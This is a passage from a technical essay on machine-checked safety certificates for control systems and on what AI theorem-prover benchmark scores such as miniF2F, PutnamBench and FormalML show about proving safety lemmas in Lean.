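The three L's are Lipschitz constants for V, the dynamics f and the controller π. To see why this is enough, consider any state x in the cell. The controller's actions at x and c differ by at most L_π τ, so the combined inputs to the dynamics differ by at most (L_π + 1)τ. With the same noise, the next states then differ by at most L_f(L_π + 1)τ, and the values of V at those states differ by at most τK. The expected next value from x is therefore below V_low, and so below V(x). Since there are finitely many cells, the smallest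 gap among them can serve as ε. The argument is much like the one for the lemma about sensor readings, with points in space instead of moments in time.

The verifier must also bound the expected value in the condition. It splits the possible noise into cells, bounds V from above in each one, and sums the bounds weighted by each cell's probability. This works only if the noise is bounded, so it doesn't directly cover normally distributed noise.

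A function that rises to a million over a short distance has a very large Lipschitz constant, which requires tiny cells. Badings and colleagues therefore train the network to represent the logarithm of V, which only has to rise to about 13.8. In their example with a 99.99% guarantee, the grid can be more than 60 times coarser in each dimension, which means over 3,600 times fewer points for a two-dimensional system. They also found a way to compute smaller Lipschitz bounds for the networks.

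With both improvements, learning and checking a pendulum certificate took 137 seconds on average. A typical problem took three to ten rounds of checking at around 20 seconds each. Without the improvements, the same task took 12 minutes for a guarantee of only 80%, and the program couldn't reliably reach 90%.

Scaling to more state variables remains a serious problem. For a robot with three state variables, the improved method reached 99.99% in under seven minutes but failed at 99.9999%. With four variables, it reached 99.99% within 90 minutes in only five of ten runs. The difficulty grows because each added variable multiplies the number of grid points. A uniform grid with 1,000 points along each axis has a million points in two dimensions and a trillion in four. A better theorem prover would not shrink that grid, though it might help someone find an argument that doesn't need one.

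### General theorems

The pendulum involves three kinds of proof work. The general theorem is that any function with the listed properties gives the stated probability. The system condition is the inequality that this pendulum and this V must satisfy. Linking lemmas, such as the argument that a calculation at the centre of a cell covers the whole cell, connect the two.

A general theorem can be hard to prove, but it only has to be proved once. According to Abate, the rules for random systems rest on standard martingale theory: maximal inequalities for avoiding unsafe states, convergence theorems for reaching a target, and a combination of the two for specifications like the pendulum's. Properties of infinite behaviour, such as returning to a charging station infinitely often, need more advanced results.

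A safety guarantee uses only one direction of this theory, that a valid certificate implies the property. Much recent work concerns the converse, whether every system with the property has a certificate. Abate and Ichtchenko (2026) gave the first rules of this kind for a very broad class of long-run properties, covering systems with countably many states. When the property holds only with some probability, their certificates can get as close as desired to the true probability. The result helps anyone searching for a certificate, but a car's safety guarantee doesn't depend on it once the certificate has passed the check.

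More theorems about systems without randomness are becoming available in machine-checked form. In *Foundations of Machine-Checked Control Theory in Lean*, Doll and Shames (2026) present what they believe is the first stability theory in Lean. Their main theorem assumes a continuous, nonnegative function V that is zero exactly on a set K and never increases along the system's paths. If the states with V below some positive level also form a compact set, then paths that start near K stay near K. The proof does not require continuous paths, so it also applies to systems that jump, such as a thermostat switching on. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), on Lean for system identification, lists two more Lean projects on control theory.

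Earlier work used other proof assistants. Doll and Shames credit Cohen and Rouhling with proving LaSalle's principle in Rocq. The principle can establish convergence even when a Lyapunov function merely doesn't increase. Jasim and Veres used Isabelle to prove the small-gain theorem, which gives a condition for two stable components to remain stable when connected in a loop. KeYmaera X, a prover for systems that combine differential equations with discrete control, can handle whole models, but it relies on outside tools such as Mathematica, whose answers the user must trust.

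Published theorems about random systems still rely mostly on paper proofs, even in work close to the guaranteed safe AI agenda. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), through its Safeguarded AI programme, helped fund both Abate and Ichtchenko's theorem and the earlier paper in which Abate and colleagues certified the biased random walk. Both papers give their proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. The basic safety theorem shouldn't be very hard to formalise, however, since most of what it needs is already in Mathlib.

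### Conditions for one system

The system condition must be checked again for every new controller, and solvers do most of the checking. SMT solvers, a common choice, are programs that determine whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints has a solution. To verify a condition, the solver searches for a state that violates it. If the solver proves that no such state exists, the condition holds.

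Abate and colleagues used the solver Z3 to look for polynomial certificates for the random walk. Starting from 10, the walk has about a 67% chance of ever reaching 0. The program proved a lower bound of 38% in about 9 seconds with quadratic polynomials, and 62% in 88 seconds with polynomials of degree five.

In *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposes a certificate and, where necessary, a controller. Each condition goes to an SMT solver or to a Lean agent, which writes a proof, reads the error messages and tries again. If the agent uses a name that doesn't exist, it can see matching Mathlib lemmas. It can't change the statement it is trying to prove.

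One of their examples has two state variables, x and y, with

x′ = y + u and y′ = −0.3x − 0.2(1 + cos x)y − 0.1x³ + v.

The system starts within 0.6 of the origin and must avoid a disc of radius 1 centred at (2, 2). The model proposed the controls u = −x/(1 + x²) and v = −y/(1 + y²), with the barrier B = 1 − x² − y², which is zero on the unit circle. The proof had to show that the controls stay within their limits and that B is nonnegative at the start, negative in the unsafe disc, and increasing whenever the state is on the circle. The last condition means that a path reaching the circle turns back inside.

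Solvers quickly verified the first three, but the cosine caused trouble with the fourth. Two of the solvers don't support cosines, another requires bounded variables, and the last ran out of its 30 seconds. The Lean agent then had to show that on the circle, the rate of change of B is positive. That rate is

2x²/(1 + x²) + 2y²/(1 + y²) + (0.2x² − 1.4)xy + 0.4(1 + cos x)y².

Since x² and y² are at most 1 and sum to 1, the first two terms add up to at least x² + y² = 1. The product xy is between −1/2 and 1/2, so the third term is at least −0.7. The last term can't be negative, so the total is at least 0.3. The agent's first two attempts failed because of a missing lemma name and a mismatched argument. The third succeeded by using `nlinarith` to combine the bounds.

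Apart from the cosine, that could be a contest problem. It's good evidence that some system conditions call for the skills that competition training develops. How much of the pendulum and of this example has a machine-checked proof is a separate matter:

| Proof work | Noisy pendulum | Example with the cosine |
|---|---|---|
| General theorem | Proof on paper | Lean |
| System condition | Numerical check in Python | SMT solvers for three parts, Lean for one |
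| Linking lemmas | Proofs on paper | Software that generates the four conditions from the general theorem |

Cao and colleagues verified 81 of 105 systems, compared with about 63 when the model had a single attempt without feedback. SMT solvers alone couldn't complete the proofs for 22 of the 81 certificates. None of the systems is random, though, so the agent never had to handle an expected value.

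The older test problems were also unrepresentative. Cao and colleagues gathered 233 entries from 15 papers and an existing benchmark, then removed duplicates, close variants and unsuitable cases, which left 80. Only seven of the 80 had five or more state variables. They argue that researchers had chosen small polynomial systems because solvers could handle them. So good results on published examples don't mean that solvers could handle a realistic model of a car.

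### Linking lemmas and what Mathlib lacks

Linking lemmas would probably take up much of a full Lean proof of the pendulum guarantee. Badings and colleagues reasonably assume that their sets are measurable and that the dynamics and controller are Lipschitz, but in Lean each assumption would have to be proved for this pendulum and this network. The proof would also have to show that the computed Lipschitz constant is valid for the network, that the exponential of the learned function is a valid certificate, and that the sum over noise cells is at least the true expected value. A mathematician would find most of these steps dull, and none is much like a contest problem.

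Mathlib has only part of the necessary background. It includes the standard theorem on existence and uniqueness of solutions to ordinary differential equations, along with Grönwall's inequality, which limits how fast a solution can grow. It also includes martingales, stopping times and Markov kernels. But Doll and Shames had to build their stability theory in a separate library, and another project has worked on Brownian motion and stochastic integrals, which are needed for systems with continuous random disturbances, like the inverted pendulum in *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (2024).

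Smaller gaps in Mathlib may cause more daily trouble. In *MathlibLemma*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) looked for everyday facts that mathematicians use without comment but Mathlib lacks. They gave 109 Mathlib files to GPT-5.1, which suggested missing lemmas, discarded those it judged false and repaired the rest until Lean accepted the statements. After they removed lemmas that a standard tactic could prove immediately, 4,028 remained. Seven models together proved 1,506 of them.

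Three of the lemmas have since entered Mathlib. One is that Grönwall's bound grows with time when its parameters are nonnegative. Another is that restricting a constant Markov kernel to a set gives the same result as restricting the underlying measure first. The third is that two random variables that are equal with probability 1 have the same central moments, and therefore the same variance. A textbook would probably leave this third lemma unproved, but in Lean it has to be proved before a larger proof can use it.

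The models proved few of the lemmas from applied fields, which include martingales and information theory. GPT-5.1, with its reasoning set to low, proved 15% of them. Two specialized provers, Goedel-Prover-V2 (32 billion parameters) and Kimina-Prover (72 billion), proved 11% and 8%. Each model had one attempt and two repairs, without library search. On the more basic lemmas, Goedel-Prover-V2 did better than GPT-5.1, proving 27% against 22%.

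Liu and colleagues attribute Goedel's lead over Kimina to training, since Goedel was trained on Mathlib and Kimina on competition problems. That's plausible, especially as Kimina is the bigger model, but the two differ in other ways and nobody varied the training data alone. The scores also understate what the models can do, because some of the statements are false. Experts with search tools and AI help tried 56 of the applied lemmas that no model had solved and proved 40. Across all fields, the most common defect in the lemmas they didn't prove was a missing hypothesis, such as integrability.

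We can't infer much from these results about a frontier agent of late 2026, which can search the library and revise its proof many times. But they suggest that filling the gaps could be cheap, since Liu and colleagues spent about $0.46 in model fees per finished proof. They submitted only six lemmas to Mathlib because volunteers have to review each one for duplication, generality and style. A safety project could avoid that review by keeping its own library, as long as somebody checked that the definitions expressed the intended concepts.

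### Whether the model fits the world

A natural objection is that proving isn't the bottleneck. The pendulum check takes a couple of minutes, but it doesn't show that a real pendulum has the assumed friction or noise. If the model is wrong, a better prover will produce theorems faster, but they still won't be relevant to the real system.

*Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that starts at distance 10 from its target. At each step it moves forward by 0.01 with probability 3/4 and slips back by 0.01 with probability 1/4. Its distance falls by 0.005 per step on average, so the distance itself is a certificate that the robot will arrive with probability 1. The paper then considers a hill between distances 7 and 3 that the model leaves out. In the steepest version, the robot always slips back when it reaches distance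 5, so it never arrives, even though the proof is still correct for the model.

They monitor the certificate while the robot is running. The monitor scores each slip +3/4 and each forward move −1/4, so the average score is zero if the model is right. It starts with a wealth of 1 and bets part of it on each score. By Ville's inequality, the wealth has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100 while the certificate's condition holds, so reaching 100 is a good reason to raise an alarm. If the monitor always bets half its wealth, a slip multiplies the wealth by 1.375 and a forward move multiplies it by 0.875. If the robot then began slipping half the time, the alarm would typically go off after about 50 steps.

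Fifty steps is fine for a slow robot on a hill, but a car could crash in fewer. The guarantee limits false alarms but not how late a true alarm may come. The robot also needs something safe to do once the alarm sounds.

Another option is to make the model broader. If the slip probability is p, the robot's distance changes by −0.01 + 0.02p on average, which is negative for every p below 1/2. The same certificate therefore works for any hill where p is at most 0.4, with an average decrease of at least 0.002 per step. In this example, covering more hills adds almost no work to the proof. In a larger system, every additional behaviour the model permits makes the condition harder to satisfy, so broadening the model to make it easier to fit to the world also makes the proof harder.

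I think the objection is right about many of today's certificates, where the systems are small and the checks take minutes. It has less force for a system whose model keeps changing. Whenever an alarm or new data leads engineers to correct the model, the old system condition no longer applies and some linking lemmas may fail too. If a new proof takes specialists six months, engineers will be reluctant to correct the model.

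## What competition scores measure

AI provers might cut those six months to days, but much of the published evidence of their ability comes from their scores on two sets of competition problems, miniF2F and PutnamBench. How well these scores predict success on safety lemmas depends on what skills the problems require.

### Two sets of problems

*MiniF2F* (Zheng, Han and Polu, 2021) contains 488 problems formalized by hand and split evenly into a validation set and a test set. Only 20 of the 244 test problems come from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), although people often call miniF2F an olympiad benchmark. Another 60 come from two easier American contests, 130 from a collection of problems graded by difficulty, and 34 from other school and undergraduate material.

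The selection favoured problems that are easy to state formally. Most are about algebra, number theory or inequalities, because the libraries of the time had little geometry or combinatorics. For word problems, Zheng and colleagues wrote the mathematical model themselves, and they discarded a problem if writing the model was most of the difficulty. An engineer who needs a safety proof for a braking lorry has to model it even when that is the hardest part.

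Some of the problems are very easy for a computer. One is to prove that ab ≤ 1 whenever a² + b² = 2. A single `nlinarith` call proves it, given the hint that (a − b)² ≥ 0, which rearranges to 2ab ≤ a² + b². A search through a fixed list of tactics, with no machine learning, solved 44 of the 244 test problems, and its proofs averaged fewer than two tactics.

*PutnamBench* (Tsoukalas, Lee and colleagues, 2024) is a harder benchmark, made of formalized problems from the Putnam, an annual contest for undergraduates in the United States and Canada. It began with 640 problems and now has 672 in Lean. Of the original 640, 226 involve analysis (limits, derivatives, integrals), which is fairly close to the lemma about a robot's safety margin. Only nine involve probability, the subject that made the noisy vehicle's proof hard. Tsoukalas and colleagues explain that such problems often need heavy probability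 theory to state and that library support was limited.

In both sets, the prover starts from a finished formal statement. Somebody has already worked out what the problem means and found the right definitions in the library, which took the PutnamBench team about 25 minutes per problem. The prover can use Mathlib, but it doesn't have to use definitions and lemmas specific to a project.

The problem statement often contains the answer too. *Discover and Prove* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) rewrote the miniF2F test set so that a prover must find whatever a human contestant would have to find, which affected 194 of the 244 problems. For example, a 1962 IMO problem asks for all real numbers that satisfy an inequality. The usual miniF2F version gives the range and asks only for a proof that every solution lies inside it, not that every number in the range is a solution.

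Giving a prover the answer to a competition problem is much like giving it the certificate for a safety proof. A prover told to use x² plus a falling allowance for the noisy vehicle skips the most inventive step, which is finding that certificate. PutnamBench offers its answer problems with and without the answers, and the version without them is better evidence about finding certificates.

### From one problem to all of them

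In 2021, a language model trained partly on Mathlib proved 24.6% of the miniF2F test problems with one attempt at each. When PutnamBench appeared in 2024, GPT-4 solved one of its 640 Lean problems with ten attempts at each. The problem it solved was to prove that for any integers a, b ≥ 2, there are positive integers x, y and z with ab = xy + xz + yz + 1, which can be done by taking x = a − 1, y = b − 1 and z = 1.

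By January 2026, small provers and agents were far apart. The PutnamBench leaderboard reproduced in *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) has the small prover Goedel-Prover-V2 at 86 problems and an agent called Aleph Prover at 668. Aleph has since finished the set, according to Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2026). Chung, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Goedel-Architect*, describe a cheaper system in which an open model plans a proof as a network of lemmas, tries to prove each one and revises the plan around the failures. Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026), in *h1*, gave frontier models a simple loop with Lean feedback and library search. Here are their results beside those of Leang and colleagues, whose training method the first section described:

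| System | Type | miniF2F test (of 244) | PutnamBench (of 672) | Effort on PutnamBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythagoras-Prover-32B, June 2026 | Small prover | 93.0% | 93 | 2,048 attempts per problem |
| Goedel-Architect, June 2026 | Agents built on an open model | 99.2% | 508 | One run, about $0.44 per problem |
| Aleph Prover, August 2026 | Agent | Not reported | 672 | Repeated runs, about $74 per problem |
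| h1 with GPT-5.5, October 2026 | Frontier agent | Not reported | 670, or 672 with retries | About $18 per problem with retries |

With help from informal proofs, Goedel-Architect also solved the last two miniF2F problems and raised its PutnamBench total to 597. The leaderboard entry in *Numina Fuse* (2026), read at the end of September, lists four systems that solved all 672 PutnamBench problems when given the answers. A fifth, Midas Prover, solved all 672 without them. Midas Prover's result is quite good evidence that the best agents can find an unknown object and then prove that it works, although a certificate may be neither neat nor unique, unlike the single formula that usually answers a contest problem.

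Small provers have not had the same success. Pythagoras-Prover solves 93% of miniF2F but only 14% of PutnamBench with the same number of attempts. *Compile to Compress* (2026) reports that Goedel-Expert, a model of about the same size, solved 110 Putnam problems. For these systems, a high score on one set of competition problems doesn't predict a high score on a harder set, so it is weak evidence about their ability to prove results outside competitions.

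An agent's score also depends on its tools and budget. Goedel-Architect's first plans solved 200 Putnam problems, and sixteen rounds of revision brought the total to 508. Gemini 3 Flash attempted a sample of 100 Putnam problems with a limit of $20 per problem. It solved 69 in Moalla and colleagues' loop and 18 in another simple loop that made it rewrite the whole proof after each check. In the weaker loop, 42% of the failed compilations stopped at an invalid library import, an error unrelated to mathematical ability.

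Logical Intelligence built Aleph to verify software, fine-tuned it to prove properties of code, and then found that it was also very good at contest problems. This suggests that the two kinds of proof require some of the same skills, but the company gives no score for the system without that fine-tuning, so the contest results may be due to the underlying model.

### Faulty problems

Faulty formal problems can make a score misleading even as a measure of contest ability. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) ran automatic checkers over 13 versions of five benchmarks, including miniF2F but not PutnamBench. The checkers produced 4,833 findings in about 10,300 problems.

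The number of distinct, confirmed defects is lower than that. Many findings are only warnings, such as a division where the checker couldn't show that the denominator is nonzero, and a fault that recurs in several versions is counted each time. In 398 cases, the checker certified a defect, such as a counterexample to the theorem or a contradiction among its hypotheses. Half of these are unproved axioms that a prover could cite in place of a proof, all in one benchmark, ProverBench. The miniF2F versions had between 0 and 13 certified defects each, and papers often don't identify the version used.

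One faulty ProverBench problem concerns integer solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy. With u = y − 2x, the equation becomes u² − 3x² = 1. The informal problem gives a formula for x and u with the two variables swapped, and the formal version also omits the definition of u, so u can be any integer. For x = 0, y = 1 and u = 0, the theorem reduces to 0 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, which is impossible, so no prover can prove it.

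Defects like this lower scores. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected by hand 20 problems that had certified defects. Two provers had solved none of them before the corrections. Afterward, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved three and Kimina-Prover-8B solved two. Other defects raise scores by making a problem too easy. When experts repaired weakened statements in ProofNet, a set of undergraduate textbook exercises, pass rates fell. A bug in older versions of Lean also gave DeepSeek-Prover-V2 at least three false successes, one on miniF2F and two on PutnamBench, because a search tactic reported success without a checked proof.

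PutnamBench has had faulty statements too. Aleph, which could compare each formal statement with the English original, found errors in 28 problems, and the maintainers accepted all its corrections. Moalla and colleagues' agent exposed errors in a collection of research conjectures by disproving the formal versions.

That ability is useful for safety work, but it mostly catches false statements. If a statement is true but too weak, it can still be proved, and nothing seems wrong. In a safety lemma, a weak statement is more dangerous than a false one, because engineers would believe they had a guarantee that they didn't have.

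### Reading, formalizing and proving together

Olympiad contestants start from a problem in words, as safety engineers usually do. Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, tested AI on the whole task of getting from words to a proof. One model translated each miniF2F problem into Lean, a small prover tried to prove the translated statement, and human experts checked whether that statement matched the original problem.

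Earlier papers had reported success rates of 97% for translation and 69% for proving. If the two steps failed independently, about 67% of the problems should have passed both, but about 36% did.

Part of the explanation is that a language model graded the translations behind the 97% figure. Lean experts who reviewed them found only about 66% correct, which alone would lower the expected result to about 46%. The other main cause is that many of miniF2F's own formal statements are easier than the original problems, so a faithful translation gives the prover a harder theorem than the ones behind its published score. Ospanov and colleagues considered 45 statements in the test set excessively simplified. After they restored the difficulty, Goedel-Prover-V2's score on these problems fell from 93% to 80%, and the older DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5's fell from 47% to 22%.

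They then corrected more than 300 formal statements, including 16 that were impossible to prove. With the best pair of models, success on the whole task rose from 49% on the original test set to 70% on the corrected one. Some of that gain came from adding the answers to the English problems; with the original competition wording, the same pair reached 62%.

These were small models from 2025, and a frontier agent that can revise its translation would probably do much better. The gap between 97% and 66% is still a serious reason for caution about letting one model check another's formal safety requirements.

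### Reasoning or recall

A model may also do well on old contest problems because it saw their solutions in training. The simplest check is to test it on new contests. Moalla and colleagues report that GPT-5.2 solved all twelve problems of the 2025 Putnam and GPT-5.6 Sol all six of the 2026 IMO, in one run per problem. They chose these models because the models predate the problems or their solutions. Goedel-Architect solved only three of six problems on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, even with informal proofs as a guide. These samples are small, but the frontier results are hard to explain by memory of particular solutions. Familiarity with the style of contest problems may still have helped, and Moalla and colleagues acknowledge they can't measure it.

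Leang and colleagues used an AI model to produce two variants of each miniF2F test problem. All five provers they tested did worse on the variants than on the original problems. Goedel-Prover-V2-32B fell from 88.1% to 83.6%, and the team's own 32-billion-parameter model fell from 89.8% to 85.0%. The provers could have memorized solutions to the original problems, but the variants could also have been harder or even false, because the team checked that each variant was well formed but not that it was provable. The team's own models had also trained on variants of the same kind.

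Li (2026), in *Evaluating the Architectural Reasoning Capabilities of LLM Provers*, used a cleaner method on 68 problems from the Natural Number Game, a Lean tutorial in which players prove basic facts about addition, multiplication and order from a few axioms. Li scrambled the names of every definition, axiom and theorem without changing the mathematics, so that a model could no longer recognize `add` or recall what people usually prove about it.

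The scrambling had six levels λ, from 0 to 1. Each character was replaced with probability λ^2.5, and some characters were inserted or deleted. At λ = 0.2, this changed only about 2% of characters, and at λ = 1 the names were random strings. Each of five models tried every problem five times at every level, giving 2,040 answers per model. The models had the earlier theorems in the prompt but no Mathlib, no powerful tactics and no feedback from Lean.

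All five models took significantly longer on the scrambled problems. Two general models, GPT-4o (p = 0.024) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (p = 0.0001), also became less accurate. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the scrambling had no effect. Li found no significant loss of accuracy for the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 (p = 0.16) and GPT-5 (p = 0.09), or for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 (p = 0.31).

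That is encouraging, since a safety project will have many unfamiliar names. But with only five runs per level, the test could easily miss a small loss, and the result for GPT-5 is close to the usual significance threshold of 0.05. The renamed theory is also still ordinary arithmetic, so a model might recognize its structure, although Li saw no model do so explicitly. Another benchmark, TaoBench, changes the definitions themselves.

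### What a perfect score leaves open

An agent that solves all of PutnamBench can write valid Lean, use its algebraic and arithmetic tactics, find library facts and repair a failing proof. It can also organize a long argument. Aleph's successful proofs averaged 924 lines and 18 theorems or lemmas, after about 2,500 calls to Lean. Such an agent should be able to prove the vehicle's condition at each fixed state trivially, and the margin lemma without much difficulty.

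Competition scores are weaker evidence that AI can prove the pendulum's linking lemmas. These lemmas depend on a project's own definitions of the controller, the network and the noise, and contest problems never require a prover to write such definitions or keep them consistent across many files. Moalla and colleagues' agent works on a single file, and they say that larger formalizations need ways to manage dependencies and share results between agents. A prover can also earn a perfect Putnam score with almost no use of measurability or conditional expectation.

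The score also doesn't show which of the leading agents would be best at proving safety lemmas. A test can distinguish two provers only by problems that one solves and the other doesn't, so it can't distinguish provers that solve everything. Scores just below the maximum are only slightly more informative. On miniF2F, 99.2% and 99.6% differ by one problem. If a prover's true success rate on such problems were 99%, its score on 244 of them would typically vary by about 0.6 percentage points by chance. A single faulty problem statement could also reverse the order of two provers.

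Models with similar scores on one test can differ more on a harder one. In Moalla and colleagues' loop, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 11 of the 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam, and its successor, Opus 4.8, solved all 12. On FormalQualBench, a set of 23 theorems at the level of PhD qualifying exams, Opus 4.7 solved 9 and Opus 4.8 solved 13.

Moalla and colleagues consider miniF2F essentially saturated and say that PutnamBench now mainly tests efficiency. Cost matters for safety proofs, but proofs that require new supporting theory may still be expensive even if contest proofs are cheap. PutnamBench can still rank small provers, which solve less than a fifth of it. It is doubtful that such a ranking holds outside competitions, because Yang and colleagues saw the order change when they moved from miniF2F to machine learning theory.

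## Small competition provers tested on machine learning theory and physics

Yang and colleagues saw that change on FormalML, a benchmark of 4,937 small proof obligations from machine learning theory. They took 2,907 from proofs that optimization algorithms converge and 2,030 from proofs about probability, mostly inequalities. These subjects are closer to safety lemmas than contest problems are. A convergence proof often shows that some quantity falls at every step, as a Lyapunov function does, and the probability inequalities limit how often a random quantity is far from its mean.

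Their main illustration is gradient descent, which looks for the minimum of a function f by repeatedly stepping downhill. If the gradient f′ is l-Lipschitz and the step size a is at most 1/l, then

f(x − a f′(x)) ≤ f(x) − (a/2)‖f′(x)‖².

The proof starts from a standard inequality for such functions, f(x′) ≤ f(x) + ⟨f′(x), x′ − x⟩ + (l/2)‖x′ − x‖². Setting x′ = x − a f′(x) turns the right side into f(x) + (la²/2 − a)‖f′(x)‖². Since la is at most 1, the coefficient of ‖f′(x)‖² is at most a/2 − a = −a/2, which gives the result.

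In Lean, a person can write these lines as a chain and leave `sorry`, a placeholder for a missing proof, after each one. The prover must replace one `sorry` with a proof. An engineer could outline the argument for the noisy vehicle in the same way and leave the individual steps to the prover.

### From proof lines to problems

Yang and colleagues generated the problems automatically from two Lean libraries, Optlib for optimization and FoML for learning theory. They wrote a tactic that records the goal before and after a line of a human proof and turns the pair into a theorem. In one example, a random variable X is measurable and lies between a and b with probability 1, and the prover must show that exp(tX) is measurable for every t. The human proof applies a lemma from the same library in one line. The proof about the noisy vehicle needs many steps like this.

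In that example, the line finishes the goal, so the problem is the goal itself. But many lines only transform a goal into a simpler one. The tactic then makes the old goal a hypothesis and the new one the statement to prove, which can be much easier than the original step. One example in the paper comes from a proof that the gradient of b·(Ax) is Aᵀb. The human's line does the hard part by expanding dot products inside an absolute value until everything cancels, which leaves 0 ≤ a‖x − y‖. In the extracted problem, the prover only has to show that 0 ≤ a‖x − y‖ when a is positive, which is immediate because a distance can't be negative.

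So a good score on FormalML is weaker evidence than it first appears that a prover can fill gaps in a proof. But the problems do have long lists of hypotheses, which contest problems lack, and they use definitions from outside Mathlib.

### Provers against ordinary tactics

Yang and colleagues tested seven models of 7 or 8 billion parameters that write a whole proof at once. The best, STP, whose training included conjectures it had generated, solved 26.96% of the problems with one attempt and 63.21% with 32. Two provers that propose one tactic at a time never got much above 25%, even when allowed 400 proposals.

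Lean's `aesop`, a proof search tactic that uses no machine learning, solved 43.29%. Trying six standard Lean tactics in turn solved 48.67%, far more than any model solved in a single attempt and more than two of the seven models solved in 32 attempts.

How the problems were extracted probably explains part of this. When the assumed old goal and the new goal differ only by a simplification, a tactic that simplifies both can make them match. A more informative score would exclude problems that ordinary tactics can solve. Liu and colleagues removed such problems from their collection of lemmas missing from Mathlib before testing any model.

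The provers did worse on longer pieces of proof. With 128 attempts, STP solved 55.5% of the problems whose human-written proof has three lines and 33.36% of those with five lines. Proof length is only a rough measure of difficulty, since Nesbitt's inequality has both a one-tactic proof and a proof of about twenty lines. Still, the drop is large, even though STP had four times as many attempts as in the main test. A complete safety proof would require many more than five lines.

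### Long reasoning and repeated failure

DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B can either plan a proof in ordinary language first or write the Lean code directly. Yang and colleagues tested both modes:

| Mode | 1 attempt | 4 attempts | 16 attempts | 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without long reasoning | 16.85% | 37.61% | 56.90% | 62.06% |
| With long reasoning | 18.43% | 28.54% | 35.93% | 39.50% |

This is one of the most reliable results in the paper, because both rows use the same model, problems and library. Yang and colleagues attribute the gap to overthinking. In one problem, the hypotheses include aa + bb = 1 and an equation containing the factor aa + bb. The goal is the same equation with that factor replaced by 1, so a single substitution proves it. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 produced 237 lines of output. Kimina-Prover produced 83 and ended with `linarith`, which can't work because that tactic needs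 ordered numbers and the two sides of the equation are vectors.

But overthinking can't be the whole explanation, because the reasoning mode is slightly better when each mode gets only one attempt. It solved 21.58% of the probability problems, against 16.40% for the other mode, which overtakes it only when both get more attempts. The reasoning mode seems to solve mostly the same problems each time, while the other mode's short attempts vary more. About 11% of the reasoning mode's attempts on optimization and 8% on probability were also unfinished, and compiled only because the proof still contained a `sorry`.

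For someone using a small prover on routine obligations, the practical lesson is to make many short attempts. That may not apply to harder steps, or to a model that receives Lean's error messages, which these provers didn't.

### Choosing a lemma

A subset of 1,547 problems requires specific lemmas from Mathlib or the local library. Yang and colleagues put candidate lemmas in the prompt and measured how much they helped. With 32 attempts and no long reasoning, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved 58.37% without candidates and 71.86% with only the correct lemmas. With a list of ten that mixed the correct lemmas with random ones, it solved 69.29%, about 11 points more than without candidates. With a list of twenty, it solved 65.80%.

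Most of the other provers gained much less. The first Goedel-Prover improved by 11 points when it saw only the correct lemmas but by only 2 points with a list of ten candidates, so it could use the right lemma but had trouble finding it in the list. STP did slightly worse with ten candidates than with none. It solved one problem in a few lines without them, but when the prompt included candidate lemmas, several of them about infinite ordinal numbers, it wrote a much longer proof that failed.

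Real library search is harder than this test because the correct lemma may not be among the results, and the wrong results are usually near misses, like `maximal_ineq` for the noisy vehicle, rather than random facts. Still, the 11-point gain was measured within one model and is much too large to be chance. A small prover with a good search tool could probably do better on safety lemmas than its unaided scores suggest, if it has been trained to use the search results.

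### One round of different training

Yang and colleagues also tried to fix the problem by training the provers further. They used their tactic to extract problems from five other Lean projects, including Mathlib and the physics library PhysLean, and used 88,174 of them for training. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Goedel-Prover-V2-8B each made eight attempts at every problem and then trained on their own successful proofs. After one round, both did substantially better on FormalML, especially when given a single attempt.

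Yang and colleagues report in their preprint that DeepSeek-Prover-V2's single-attempt score rose by about 20%. This could mean a rise of 20 percentage points, from about 17% to 37%, or a relative gain, which would bring the score only to about 20%. The first reading fits their description of the improvement better.

The gain is good evidence that the low scores partly reflect what the provers were trained on. But the new training problems had the same artificial form as the test, so some of the improvement may come from learning that the proof of the new goal usually depends on the assumed old one. That would not help in a real proof, where the old goal is not given as a hypothesis.

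### College physics with an unfamiliar library

*Lean4Physics* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested provers on 200 problems from college textbooks and physics competitions. It also introduced a library, PhysLib, which gives each physical quantity a unit. In one problem, an object's position is given by both at²/2 + v₀t and 3t² − 2t, in metres and seconds, and the prover must show that a is 6 m/s² and v₀ is −2 m/s. The algebra is easy, but the proof must also handle the units correctly.

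Each model had 16 attempts at each problem, both with and without the text of PhysLib in the prompt:

| Model | Without PhysLib | With PhysLib |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 11.5% | 14.5% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 10.0% | 13.0% |
| Kimina-Prover-8B | 9.0% | 12.5% |
| GPT-4o | 2.0% | 13.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.0% | 34.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.5% | 39.5% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the skill small provers learned from mathematics transfers poorly to physics. The table suggests, more specifically, that the small provers fell behind because they gained so little from access to the library. They were ahead when no model had it. This is a serious weakness for safety work, because safety projects will also have their own definitions of states, controllers and noise.

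The gap may not be due to competition training, though, because the general models in the table are also much larger. Li and colleagues also tested two general models with about 8 billion parameters, and neither solved more than 6.5%. The three small provers are about the same size and did about twice as well, so their Lean training evidently helped in physics too.

The problems aren't much like safety lemmas. One of the hardest is about a rope wrapped around a post, whose tension T grows with the angle θ according to T′ = μT. The formal statement includes the solution to this differential equation, log(T(θ)/T(0)) = μθ for the full angle, as a hypothesis, so the prover only has to rearrange it. Low scores on such problems are evidence about how provers handle unfamiliar definitions and units, but not much evidence about whether they can reason about motion over time.

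### Research projects and analysis

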